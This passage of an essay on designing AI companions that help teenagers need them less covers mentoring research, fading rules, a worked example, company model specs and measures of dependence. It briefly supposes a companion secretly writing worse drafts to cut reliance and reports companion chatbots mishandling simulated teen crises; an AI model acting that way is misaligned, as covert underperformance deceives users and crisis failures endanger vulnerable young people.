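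| Length of the relationship | Share of mentored youths | Clear differences from similar youths without a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 6% | Lower self-worth and less confidence in schoolwork |
| 3 to 6 months | 13% | Better relationship with parents, less hitting |
| 6 to 12 months | 36% | Less truancy and drug use |
| 12 months or more | 45% | Higher self-worth, more confidence in schoolwork, better relationships with parents, less drug and alcohol use, among others |

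The trial randomised who could have a mentor, but not how long the mentor stayed. Teenagers who were already struggling may have been harder to befriend, so their relationships may have ended sooner without the ending doing any harm. Grossman and Rhodes tried to correct for this by predicting the length of each relationship partly from whether the child moved out of the area or gained a second parent at home, either of which made the child ineligible for the programme. They assumed that these events affected how the child was doing only by cutting the mentoring short.

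Several benefits of staying together for a year remained after this correction, but the evidence of harm from short relationships became much weaker. The fall in self-worth disappeared, and of ten outcomes only drinking was clearly worse. The method also barely predicted which short relationships would be shortest (a correlation of 0.02), so it can't show whether early endings hurt. Its main assumption is doubtful too, because a house move or a new stepfather can upset a child whether or not the relationship ends. The striking results for endings within three months come from only about 23 young people.

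A later study of mentoring in schools, *The Test of Time in School-Based Mentoring*, followed 1,139 pupils in the same charity's programmes. Pupils whose mentor stayed did better academically by the end of the year, and those whose mentor left early were no better or worse off. Pupils who received a replacement after their first mentor left early did worse. The programmes didn't choose these pupils at random, but the result gives reason to doubt that a company can make up for a lost companion by offering a new character.

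Mentors often leave because they feel overwhelmed or unappreciated. In any given month, mentoring relationships were about twice as likely to end if the young person had been referred for being too dependent on adults. A chatbot doesn't tire of a demanding teenager and can remain available until she is ready to do without it.

Grossman and Rhodes also suspected, but didn't test, that endings hurt less in programmes that follow the school year, because everyone knows from the start when they will finish. Psychotherapists who treat adolescents also commonly agree on an ending in advance, and they use some of the last sessions to talk about it. But a therapist can see how a boy takes the news and offer him another month, while a chatbot may have to judge his reaction from a reply as short as "ok".

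### Stepping back without seeming to reject

Adolescents are especially sensitive to rejection. Grossman and Rhodes write that those with a history of rejection may see even minimal or ambiguous signs that a relationship won't continue as deliberate rejection. Shorter or slower replies from a companion are such signs. A girl who confides something embarrassing on Monday and gets a cooler reply on Tuesday will probably blame what she said, because she doesn't know that the companion is following a schedule for fading.

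A companion can avoid some of this by staying equally warm while it gives less help with specific tasks, and by explaining the change before it happens. For example, it could tell a girl that she wrote her last three apologies herself, and ask whether she would like to try the next one without suggestions. A lonely girl may still hear this praise as a polite dismissal, but she would have less reason to if she could turn the suggestions back on whenever she liked.

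That seems to conflict with the finding that people recover more easily from a loss they consider final. But the adults who kept trying to revive their companions had no reliable way to do so, whereas this girl would get her suggestions back at once. A firm ending makes more sense for someone who wants to stop altogether, like the user whose rules forbade one last message. The same app could offer both a reversible ending and a firm one, as long as it made clear which she was choosing.

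Before any ending, the user needs to know what will change, on what date, and whether the change is permanent. No study has established how much notice is enough. Soulmate's users had a week's notice, and many still grieved. Companies can also give users a copy of their conversations, as Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend, but the user who kept remaking a companion used such an archive to do it. For a teenager, a short record of what she learned might be safer than a file she can load into another chatbot.

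A teenager losing her companion also needs a person to talk to, and that person needs warning as well. Moxie's closure showed how hard it is for parents to comfort a child when they have only just heard the news themselves. A teenager who has hidden her companion from her parents may prefer to talk to an aunt or a school counsellor, and the app could ask her to choose someone long before anything changes. If she can't think of anyone, a planned ending should wait until she has found an adult she is willing to talk to.

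## Specifying the goal: what should fade, when, and who decides

Before a companion can warn a teenager that it will soon do less for her, its developer has to decide what it will stop doing and why. The goal of becoming "less needed" is too vague to settle this. The developer needs a specific target, a rule for moving towards it, and some idea of whose wishes count when a fifteen-year-old and her parents disagree.

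### Why less use is the wrong target

Reducing the time young users spend with the companion would be the simplest target, since companies can easily record it, but a poor one, because a useless companion would meet it best. A model trained to keep conversations short could learn to reply coldly, especially to the users who talk longest, since that would reduce total time most. Many of those users may be lonely. A girl who gave up on the companion and installed a less scrupulous company's app would also help meet the target.

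Good help can also increase use for a while. A boy who starts attempting the difficult conversations he has always avoided will have more to ask about.

A better target is how well a young person manages when the companion is absent. That depends on what she can do herself and on which people she can turn to. Let $a_1$ be her independent performance at some later date, counting only abilities that she can gain and wants to gain, and let $h_1$ be the human support she can reach by then. Let $a_0$ and $h_0$ be what these would have been if she had never had the companion. The developer then tries to make

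$$G = (a_1 - a_0) + w\,(h_1 - h_0)$$

as large as possible without letting either bracket fall below zero. The weight $w$ sets how much a gain in human support counts compared with a gain in ability. The condition on the brackets means that a companion can't make up for costing a girl her friends by teaching her to write better apologies.

The formula doesn't include time spent with the companion, so a change in that time doesn't by itself change $G$. A useless companion leaves a girl as she would have been without it and scores zero. Chats she simply enjoys don't lower $G$ unless she loses an ability or a friend because of them. The comparison with $a_0$ matters because teenagers mature without a companion. Many fifteen-year-olds apologise better than they did at fourteen, and a companion shouldn't get credit for that.

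The formula doesn't cover everything a good companion does. Comforting a boy whose grandfather has died or keeping a chronically ill girl company on bad days is worth doing even if it adds nothing to $G$. So $G$ should guide which help the companion withdraws, and the developer needs other standards for the rest of what it does.

Nobody can observe $a_0$ for a particular girl, because she can't both have the companion and never have had it. A developer can only estimate it by comparing groups of users, which is enough to judge a product. But the companion also needs a simpler rule for deciding how much to help one girl on a given evening.

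### Four rules for fading

A fixed schedule is the easiest rule to build. The companion might write drafts in the first month, show examples in the second and only ask questions in the third. The user knows what to expect, and an outsider can check that the companion followed the schedule.

Kadir (2026), in *LearnAdapt Praxis*, describes a simple working version for adults who are learning to design AI services for their workplaces. A learner first writes a starting answer, which the application locks. An AI coach then helps her develop her design, with instructions to ask one short question at a time and avoid doing the work for her. After she has recorded some tests of her design, she starts a final task with a new scenario, and the application switches off the coach and hides her earlier work. To finish, she must submit a long enough answer and declare that she worked independently.

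Kadir calls this a "coarse withdrawal point" and doesn't claim it adapts to the learner. The coach disappears at the same stage for everyone, whether or not they are ready. He tested the application on 120 scripted projects, and it refused all 120 requests for coaching during the final task. So the switch works, but because no people took part, the test can't show whether anyone learns more this way. As Kadir points out, a learner could also open another chatbot.

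An AI companion that reduced its help on a fixed schedule would withdraw it from a girl who still needed it, and would keep writing drafts for one who was ready to do without them after a week.

Another rule is to reduce help when the user shows that she can manage with less. CoMeT, the programming tutor, does this within a single task, but most of a companion's evidence is what the user chooses to tell it. A user who likes being helped may notice that each success reduces the help she gets, which gives her a reason to seem less able than she is.

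Letting the user set the pace removes that reason and respects her wishes. But the users who depend most on a companion may never choose to rely on it less. Many students switched off an AI tutor's restrictions when given the option. A girl may also be choosing ten minutes before a conversation she dreads, when almost anyone would ask for a draft.

The last rule is that the companion stays fully available but never starts contact. This works well when a young person uses it for comfort. It does little to reduce the reliance of a girl who opens the app before every hard conversation, because she needs no reminder and can get a complete draft of what to say each time.

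A developer can combine these rules, because they fail in different ways. The companion could let the user start all contact from the first day. When she shows she can manage with less coaching, the companion could offer to reduce it, and she could accept or refuse. The calendar would determine only when she reviews the arrangement with someone she trusts.

### A worked example

Hanna is an invented 15-year-old who asks her companion what to say before every hard conversation, such as telling her volleyball coach that she will miss practice or asking a friend to return a jacket. In September she tells it that she would like to handle these conversations herself, except the ones with her father, which she finds hardest. When the app asks her to name an adult she trusts, she chooses her aunt.

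The companion has five levels of help:

| Level | What the companion does before a hard conversation |
|---|---|
| 4 | Writes a draft |
| 3 | Shows how someone might handle a different situation, and leaves the wording to Hanna |
| 2 | Asks what she wants from the conversation and how the other person might react |
| 1 | Reads her plan if she likes, and comments only on points she asks about |
| 0 | Gives no help beforehand, but is happy to hear how it went |

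At levels 1 to 4, the companion helps only after Hanna has written down what she would say. This idea is borrowed from the locked starting answer in Praxis. The companion is equally friendly at every level, and she can talk to it about other things for as long as she likes.

A conversation counts as a success if Hanna made her own attempt first, managed with the help available at her level and then had the conversation. The other person's reaction doesn't count, because a friend can take offence at a good apology. A conversation counts as a setback if she puts it off for more than three days or asks for more help than her level provides. She gets the extra help at once. Conversations she doesn't mention count as neither, so the companion has no reason to question her about them.

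Let $L_t$ be the level of help at conversation $t$. The rule is

$$L_{t+1} = \begin{cases} L_t - 1 & \text{after two successes in a row, if Hanna agrees and fading isn't suspended} \\ L_t + 1 & \text{after two setbacks in a row} \\ L_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The level stays between 0 and 4, and the count restarts whenever the level changes. This rule is deliberately slower than CoMeT's, because one good conversation may only show that the other person was kind.

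Four conditions suspend fading. While any of them applies, help can increase but not decrease:

- **Crisis.** If Hanna mentions suicide, self-harm or immediate danger, the companion stops coaching and helps her reach a person.
- **Bereavement.** Fading stops when someone close to her dies, and resumes when she feels ready. A fixed number of weeks would make little sense here.
- **Abuse at home.** A companion that encouraged her to confront a violent parent alone could put her in danger. It should help her reach an adult outside the home, and it shouldn't alert the parent she is afraid of.
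- **No trusted adult.** If she couldn't name anyone, helping her find someone would come before reducing any help. Otherwise the suspension could last for years and leave her with only the companion.

A chatbot will sometimes misjudge whether one of these conditions applies. When the evidence is unclear, it should suspend fading, because a few unnecessary weeks of help would probably do much less harm than withdrawing help from a girl in danger.

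Here is how eight weeks might go, with no more than two hard conversations a week:

| Week | What happens | Level at start → end | Minutes with the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hanna tells her coach about the missed practice and asks for her jacket back. Two successes. | 4 → 3 | 95 |
| 2 | She asks a teacher for more time and tells her lab partner that he isn't doing his share. Two successes. | 3 → 2 | 85 |
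| 3 | She turns down a party invitation, but then asks for a draft to tell a friend that a joke hurt her. One success, one setback. | 2 → 2 | 90 |
| 4 | She sorts out a double booking and apologises for being late. Two successes. | 2 → 1 | 60 |
| 5 | Her best friend stops replying. She asks for a draft, and later puts off a talk with another friend for four days. Two setbacks. | 1 → 2 | 120 |
| 6 | Her grandmother dies, which suspends fading. She still manages two hard conversations at level 2. | 2 → 2 | 210 |
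| 7 | Fading is still suspended. She has one hard conversation, a success. | 2 → 2 | 160 |
| 8 | She feels ready to go on, and the count starts again. Two successes. | 2 → 1 | 70 |

The relapse in week 5 sets Hanna back one level, which she regains in week 8. In week 6 she is grieving and uses the companion more than in any other week, but she still plans both of her hard conversations herself. A developer who wanted to minimise use would count that week as the worst of the eight.

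By then she needs much less coaching than in September. The rule doesn't cover her conversations with her father, so the companion still writes drafts for those. She may want to change that one day, and the companion can ask her about it at a review.

The numbers in this example are guesses. No study has shown whether two successes are enough, or whether three days is a long delay for a fifteen-year-old. Hanna could also claim a conversation that never happened, or copy her "own" attempt from another chatbot. She gains little by pretending to struggle, though, since setbacks bring more drafting but no extra warmth. In New York, she might have to keep the record of her progress herself because of the state's rule on memory.

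### What AI companies ask of their models

Two of the companies whose chatbots young people use as companions have published long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses in training its models, accepts forms of reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection." For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. The case is different if she has said that she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

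By this standard, writing Hanna's messages might have been acceptable before her wish in September, but a companion that kept writing all of them afterwards would be ignoring what she had asked for.

Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to provide emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. They want it to be engaging only in the way a "trusted friend who cares about our wellbeing" is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. This resembles the target above, since it concerns the person's life as a whole and doesn't count time with Claude as a harm in itself.

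Askell and Carlsmith write in Claude's constitution that Claude should either help as well as it can or be open about where it is holding back. A companion that secretly wrote worse drafts so that Hanna would stop asking for them would break this rule, even if she did stop. To reduce its help openly, it would have to tell her that it was moving from writing drafts to giving examples.

They also generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, except where mistakes could be severe or people might manipulate the model. They worry, for instance, that a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations could learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A developer could apply the same distinction here. Firm rules suit the response to a crisis, but deciding whether Hanna's question needs an example or only a nudge takes judgment. The five levels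 are probably more useful as a default than as a rule for every message.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, and organised it around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. If "act for themselves" includes acting without the chatbot, this value comes close to the aim of a companion that becomes less needed over time.

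OpenAI's revised Model Spec is more explicit about guessing what users would want on reflection. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help her think about it, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made.

A companion therefore needs the user's agreement before it fades. If Hanna had never mentioned wanting to manage alone, the companion could point out that it had written her last nine messages and ask whether she was happy with that. A prediction that she would be grateful at twenty wouldn't justify withholding drafts. Askell and Carlsmith also allow Claude to infer that dependence isn't in someone's interest, though they warn against paternalism.

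Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. Reliance on a companion produces many such cases. On Sunday afternoon, a boy may want to rely on his companion less, but on Monday morning he may want it to write everything for him. It isn't clear which wish the model should follow.

### Rules for users under 18

In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). The company developed them with the American Psychological Association, according to eWeek's *Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT*. Under the principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety ahead of its other functions when the two conflict, and encourage support from people over counselling from the chatbot. It should also suit its language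 to teenagers and be clear about what it can do.

Encouraging a young person to seek support from other people serves the second half of the target, $h_1$. But it doesn't determine how much of a difficult message ChatGPT should write for a girl who has a supportive family and still asks it to write the whole thing.

OpenAI built on these principles in August 2026 with a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, users are placed in it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, reports that it guides pupils towards solutions to their schoolwork instead of supplying them. OpenAI also bars it from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user. A developer could limit help with hard conversations similarly, by moving from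 writing drafts for the user to asking them questions, but guidance that stayed the same for three years wouldn't be fading.

Written principles also don't guarantee how a model behaves. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, from Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, reports on tests of ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and the parent received no alert. The institute rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Its parent organisation campaigns against companions for minors, which could have influenced the rating but is less likely to explain the missing alerts. If a fading companion relied on such alerts in a crisis, it could step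 back from a suicidal girl while her parents assumed they would be told.

### Whether a minor's endorsement can set the goal

Askell and Carlsmith describe users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them". A thirteen-year-old isn't an adult, so it is less clear how much weight to give what she would endorse on reflection.

One reason for doubt is that her values are still changing. At thirteen she may be glad to have a companion that settles every quarrel for her, and at seventeen she may wish she had learned to do it herself. An adult can change her mind too, but she has usually had more chance to find out what she gives up. The companion may also have shaped the girl's opinion. If she has talked over every important decision with it for two years, she may well talk this one over with it too, and a product that benefits from her answer shouldn't help her reach it.

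But ignoring what she wants would also be a mistake, because she knows better than anyone which conversations frighten her and which help she would miss. If adults impose a goal she doesn't share, she can install another chatbot or tell the companion whatever gets it to keep writing drafts for her. It would also be odd to give her no say in a plan meant to help her run more of her own life.

Hanna's endorsement can therefore matter a good deal without being decisive. It carries more weight if someone other than the companion asks her on an ordinary day, and if she gives much the same answer a month later. She could talk it over with her aunt, who gains nothing from Hanna's use of the app.

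Suppose a fifteen-year-old thinks carefully and still wants the companion to write all her apologies. An adult could reasonably make that choice, just as an adult might choose not to learn to code. But there is a case for encouraging a minor to write some herself, because she can't easily judge the value of an ability she has never had, and she can return to using the companion's drafts if she prefers them. The companion could suggest one attempt a month and explain why. It shouldn't refuse to help until she agrees to try, since she may then avoid apologizing altogether.

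The case for overriding her is much weaker when she has friends, sleeps enough and only wants to tell the companion about her week.

### Dividing the decisions

Hanna, her parents and any clinician treating her each know something the others don't. The company knows less about her life than they do, but it controls the product. A reasonable division would look like this:

| Decision | Who should make it |
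|---|---|
| Which abilities to work on, and whether to accept less help | The young person |
| Whether to keep talking to the companion for company | The young person, within any limits on time |
| Whether a younger child may have a companion, and at what hours | Parents, with the child's say growing as she gets older |
| Whether to pause or resume fading during treatment | The young person and her clinician together |
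| Whether the companion may send reminders or use guilt to keep her talking | Nobody; the company should rule these out for all minors |

OpenAI already gives parents some of this role. Elgan reports that parents can block access at set times, and that either a parent or the teenager can choose hours when ChatGPT guides the teenager through schoolwork instead of giving answers. Parents can't read the conversations, and alerts give them only limited information. This seems a sensible balance for a fifteen-year-old, who may need to complain about her parents in private. But parents who control only the hours may come to treat fewer hours as the goal, which is the same mistake a developer would make by minimising use.

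Some parents will also want the companion to fade faster than their child can manage, perhaps because they dislike it. Others will never look at the settings. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) accepts that responsibility for safety shouldn't fall mainly on parents or young people, and that companies should build in safeguards by default. By that standard, a girl whose parents take no interest should still get a companion that offers to do less for her as she improves.

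Clinicians matter most when a girl relies on the companion for some reason other than a lack of skill. Someone with severe social anxiety may know exactly what to say and still ask the companion to check it every time. Her therapist might want her to stop checking sooner than she would under Hanna's rule, because the reassurance could be keeping the fear going. For a girl recovering from a suicide attempt, the therapist might leave her use of the companion unchanged for months. But most young users have no therapist, so the companion's ordinary rule has to be cautious enough to work without one.

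When the people involved disagree, it helps to ask what each stands to gain. Suppose Hanna's father wants the companion to stop helping her by Christmas, but Hanna still wants help with the conversations she has with him. He can reasonably limit how late at night she uses it. But because he is the other person in those conversations, Hanna should decide whether to keep that help, and she can ask her aunt's opinion.

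## Measuring whether a young person needs the companion less

A girl uses her companion less when she learns to handle her own quarrels, but also when she gets bored, when a cold reply hurts her, or when she installs another chatbot. The company's records look the same in all four cases, so a developer that wants its companion to become less needed has to measure something besides use.

### A thousand users whose use halves

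Suppose a company's AI companion has 1,000 users aged 13 to 17. In September, each user spends 20 hours with it, for a total of 20,000 hours. By March, the monthly total has fallen to 10,000 hours.

| What happened by March | Users | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| They handle more themselves, or have more people to turn to | 250 | 8 | 2,000 |
| They got bored, and little else in their lives changed | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
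| A reply or an update hurt them, and they left | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| They moved most of their conversations to another chatbot | 250 | 4 | 1,000 |
| They came to use the companion more | 100 | 40 | 4,000 |

The company could truthfully announce that nine in ten young users had cut down. It could also claim that they now need its companion half as much, but hours of use don't measure need. Only a quarter of them changed in the way a fading companion is meant to bring about, and another quarter may be talking to chatbots as much as ever. The average also doesn't reflect the 100 users who doubled their time and now account for 40% of the remaining hours.

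A satisfaction survey inside the app would make the picture rosier still, because the 100 users who left hurt would never see it.

A comparison group would help with part of the problem. If the company randomly gave other teenagers a version that doesn't fade, and their use also halved, fading probably wasn't the reason for the drop. But if use fell further with the fading version, the extra drop could still come from users whom that version had hurt or driven to a competitor.

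### How few safeguards anyone has evaluated

Researchers have seldom checked whether protections for young users work. For the October 2026 review *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, Pratyasha Saha and two colleagues searched eight computing venues, screened 735 papers, and kept 100 empirical studies of AI and people under 18. They listed the risks and countermeasures in each study and recorded whether each countermeasure had only been proposed, or had been designed, built or evaluated.

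Of 52 countermeasures, 24 were only proposals and 13 had reached evaluation. Those evaluations often measured technical performance, such as accuracy, instead of whether young people were harmed less. None tested a safeguard after users had had time to find ways around it. This matters for a companion that gradually withdraws its help, because a user may learn what to tell it to keep the help coming.

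Several countermeasures were forms of scaffolding in educational software, such as giving hints before answers or withdrawing help once a pupil understood. No study tested whether pupils became less reliant on AI over time. For companions, researchers had suggested adding natural stopping points and encouraging users to reconnect with people offline, but nobody had followed users long enough to learn whether these reduce attachment or dependence.

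The search covered English-language computing research, so it could have missed a trial in a clinical journal. But many designers of such systems publish in computing venues, and the search did not find the basic test of a fading companion in any of them.

### Asking users whether they depend on it

Researchers usually measure dependence with questionnaires. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, found at least seven for chatbots. In most, people rate how much they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they would be anxious if they couldn't use a chatbot. A 22-item scale described in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* includes a statement about trying to cut down and never succeeding for long, which comes close to measuring dependence as reliance that is hard to reduce.

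Other items are poorly suited to measuring dependence on a companion. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026) examines a questionnaire with a relationship dependency item that reads "It helps me feel less alone when I need to talk to someone". A girl whose illness keeps her in bed could agree strongly because the companion does what she wants it to do. A score that stayed high for years wouldn't show that anything had gone wrong.

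Vasiliu also worries about circular reasoning. Several questionnaires borrow their items from research on smartphone or social-media addiction, so researchers may find something that looks like addiction because they wrote its symptoms into the questions. In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies and found researchers using "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One study intended to measure reliance had measured emotional bonding instead. Most of the studies questioned people only once, and 20 of the 37 used university students.

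Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Initial Psychometric Evaluation of the Problematic Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Scale* that questionnaires validated on minors are rarer. They tested theirs on 19,484 Chinese pupils in grades 4 to 9. The five-item scale of emotional dependence in Wei, Chueng and Liu's *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence* (2026) may be more useful for companions. They tested it on 5,855 participants and found that it worked the same way for both sexes and at different stages of school. They designed it to separate emotional dependence from time spent, which a developer needs to avoid counting a grieving girl's long conversations against the companion.

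A questionnaire can give consistent answers and still be poor at detecting change. *Artificial intelligence dependency in college students*, a review, reports good consistency for the established scales but calls for more evidence that they detect change and predict later outcomes. Without that evidence, an unchanged score after a year could mean that a teenager is as dependent as before, or that the questions aren't sensitive enough to detect her progress.

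Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the companion. Vasiliu describes a study of Chinese adolescents, aged about 13 on average. At first, 17% met the researchers' threshold for AI dependence, and a semester later 24% did. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. A boy's score may fall in the spring because the bully in his class has changed schools and he is less anxious.

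People's descriptions of their own dependence don't match the scales well either. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Seventy-four agreed that they were dependent on chatbots, but even they, as a group, leaned towards disagreeing with the items on existing dependence scales. The scales are modelled on addiction and may miss a milder everyday dependence, or some of these young adults may call themselves dependent when they only use a handy tool a lot. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, and only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship.

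Milton and colleagues found that people who felt dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day and had greatly increased their use, while those who didn't feel dependent typically used them several times a week. Session length didn't distinguish the two groups. A teenager who spends two minutes checking each message with her companion would fit the pattern of the dependent group, but a limit on long sessions would never affect her.

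### Liking a companion and wanting it

Users may enjoy a companion less and still find it harder to give up. Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the drive to go back to it). The two usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge, most severely in addiction. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they diverge with chatbots.

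The researchers made five versions of one language model by strengthening or weakening a pattern in its internal activity that makes it seek a relationship with the user. The coldest version was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and one topic, either their emotional lives or British politics. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

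After each conversation, people rated how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, which measured liking. Once a week, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which was the main measure of wanting. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at parting, however, grew by about 2 points a week overall, and slightly faster with warmer chatbots. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones. Most of the growth came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

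Kirk and colleagues then sorted people by how their own ratings had moved:

| | Wanted it more | Did not want it more |
|---|---|---|
| **Liked it more** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liked it less** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers see signs of dependency in the 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed this pattern, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When people also talked about their emotions, the estimate rose to one extra person for every 11, or about 9 points.

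The 23% isn't an estimate of how many people became dependent, because ratings vary from week to week and some people would be counted in it even if nothing about them had changed. The difference between the warm and cold versions is better evidence, because chance should affect both about equally. People can also feel sad that something is ending because of an ordinary, harmless attachment. All the participants were adults, so the size of the effect in teenagers is unknown.

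A young person's falling enthusiasm for a fading companion is poor evidence that they need it less. A boy could rate his companion nine out of ten in September and six in March, yet find it harder to spend an evening without it in March. A company that collects only ratings would think he was losing interest.

Kirk and colleagues tried to check people's answers against their behavior. At the end, participants could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more sadness at parting than those who didn't (65.6 versus 35.9). Saying goodbye takes little effort, but it is a behavior rather than a self-report, and researchers could offer teenagers the same choice.

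### What logs reveal about ability

Logs are more useful when they record what a user does in a conversation as well as how long it lasts. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (October 2026), Li, Bianchi and colleagues looked for habits that predict how well people manage alone. They had 111 adults use a chatbot to help them play a puzzle from Othello, a board game in which players capture discs by trapping them. The chatbot would give the best move to anyone who asked. Everyone then played two similar puzzles without help.

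The researchers sorted the messages by type and compared each person's habits with their results:

| Habit with the chatbot | Correlation with score while helped | Correlation with score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's own thinking | −0.05 | +0.36 |
| Asking for the move | +0.38 | −0.22 |

People who often asked for the move did better while they had help and worse once it was gone, so a company that judged users by their results with the chatbot would have wrongly favoured this habit.

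An earlier experiment by the same team, with 139 people playing Connect Four, linked explaining one's thinking to better play alone. The Othello study included 100 people who never had a chatbot. Chatbot users who explained their thinking in at least 40% of their messages later held 1.8 more discs per game than this group, on a 64-square board. Chatbot users as a whole did no better than the people without one.

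A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the differences between people. Li and colleagues didn't assign anyone to think aloud, so people who enjoy working things out may both explain themselves more and play better. Prior skill, as far as the researchers measured it, didn't explain the link. Participants also did the puzzles without help later in the same session, so the result is little evidence of how they would do over the next month.

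The nearest equivalent for Hanna, the invented 15-year-old with the five levels of help, is how often she writes her own attempt before asking for anything. Her companion could easily count this, but a rise would be a good sign only while she writes the attempts for her own benefit. Because the companion requires an attempt before it helps, she might type three words on a tired evening just to meet the requirement, and the count would still go up.

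A companion's logs can't include a young person's use of other chatbots or conversations with people. An empty log also doesn't prove that an attachment has ended. *Systemization of Knowledge* quotes a teenager who had deleted Character.AI and wrote, "I still think about my characters every day."

### Managing without it

The most direct evidence of ability comes from a task done without the companion. A researcher could ask Hanna to talk through one disagreement with a trained actor in September and another in June. Raters who didn't know which kind of companion she had would score the recordings. Because little is at stake in this test, she might be tactful and direct with the actor but then avoid her best friend for a week, afraid of what will happen if they talk. So the researcher should also ask her which difficult conversations she has had lately and which she has put off.

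No task can measure comfort in the same way, but a researcher could ask what Hanna did on her last bad evening, whether it helped, and whom she told.

Short questions on a young person's phone a few times a week would track her contact with people more accurately than asking her to recall it at the end of term. Counting the hours she spends with people is crude, because six lunches beside classmates who ignore her would count for more than one with a close friend. It would be better to ask whether she has someone she would ring if she were frightened at night, and whether she rang them the last time she was. Her messages would show more, but they also belong to friends who never agreed to be studied.

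Other people can correct what a young person says about herself, though each sees only part of her life. The Pew survey found that many parents don't know their teenager uses a chatbot. A teacher sees her in group work but not in the evening. A friend might notice that her apologies have started to sound like her own words. But anyone the researchers approach will learn that she has a companion, so she should choose whom they ask.

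A planned break is a more direct test than a questionnaire of how much a young person feels they need the companion. Common Sense Media asked children to guess how hard a month without AI would be. During a week's break on agreed dates, researchers could observe, for example, whether Hanna goes ahead on Wednesday with the conversation she was dreading or waits until the companion is back.

A young person's sadness during a week's break from her companion is hard to interpret. If she misses it and calls her aunt, she is attached to it and managing well. If she feels calm because she spent the week on another chatbot, researchers learn very little from the break. They would need to ask about other chatbots without making her feel caught out, and make sure she could reach a person quickly if the week went badly.

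### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

Following teenagers takes a year, but companies can test a model's replies in an afternoon. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Hugging Face released INTIMA, a benchmark of messages like those people send to AI companions. It sorts a model's replies by whether they strengthen the companionship, set a boundary or do neither.

Kirk and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. They gave each model the same 100 prompts, and another model scored how relationship-seeking the replies were, from 1 to 10. Scores rose by almost one point a year. By 2025 the typical model scored close to the moderate level at which people in the four-week trial became most attached. A developer could use such a test to check whether an update had raised its companion's score.

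Other researchers have tested child safety by posing as teenagers. *Systemization of Knowledge* reports that in simulated crises involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or drug use, companion chatbots responded inappropriately nearly 80% of the time and pointed to relevant help in only 10% of cases. Results like these are reason enough to keep a product away from minors, whatever its benefits.

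A companion's passing score is much weaker evidence, because the outcome depends on what the user does next. A companion can suggest ringing a friend in every conversation for a year and get full marks each time, even if the boy using it never rings anyone. The same question can also help one girl and hurt another. If the companion asks what she wants to say, a confident girl may start writing, but a frightened one may close the app.

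Most tests also use short exchanges. *Systemization of Knowledge* reports that some systems lost earlier instructions as conversations grew longer, so a companion that stays emotionally distant in its first reply may not do so in its fiftieth.

A developer who trained a companion only to score well on a test that penalises seeking a relationship could end up with something like the coldest chatbot in Kirk and colleagues' trial. That chatbot would do very well on such a test, but of the people who chose to say goodbye to it, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

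### A trial with young users

To find out whether a fading companion works, researchers would have to assign young people to groups at random and follow them. They could use the four groups proposed earlier: an ordinary companion, one whose coaching fades, a tool-like chatbot that coaches in the same way, and a break from chatbots. Comparing the fading companion with the break gives the nearest available estimate of $G$, the gain in ability and human support over never having had a companion. The estimate is imperfect because a teenager who gives up a companion may differ from one who never had one.

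The trial could run like this:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the start | Each teenager does the task with an actor, reports on contact with people, and names a trusted adult |
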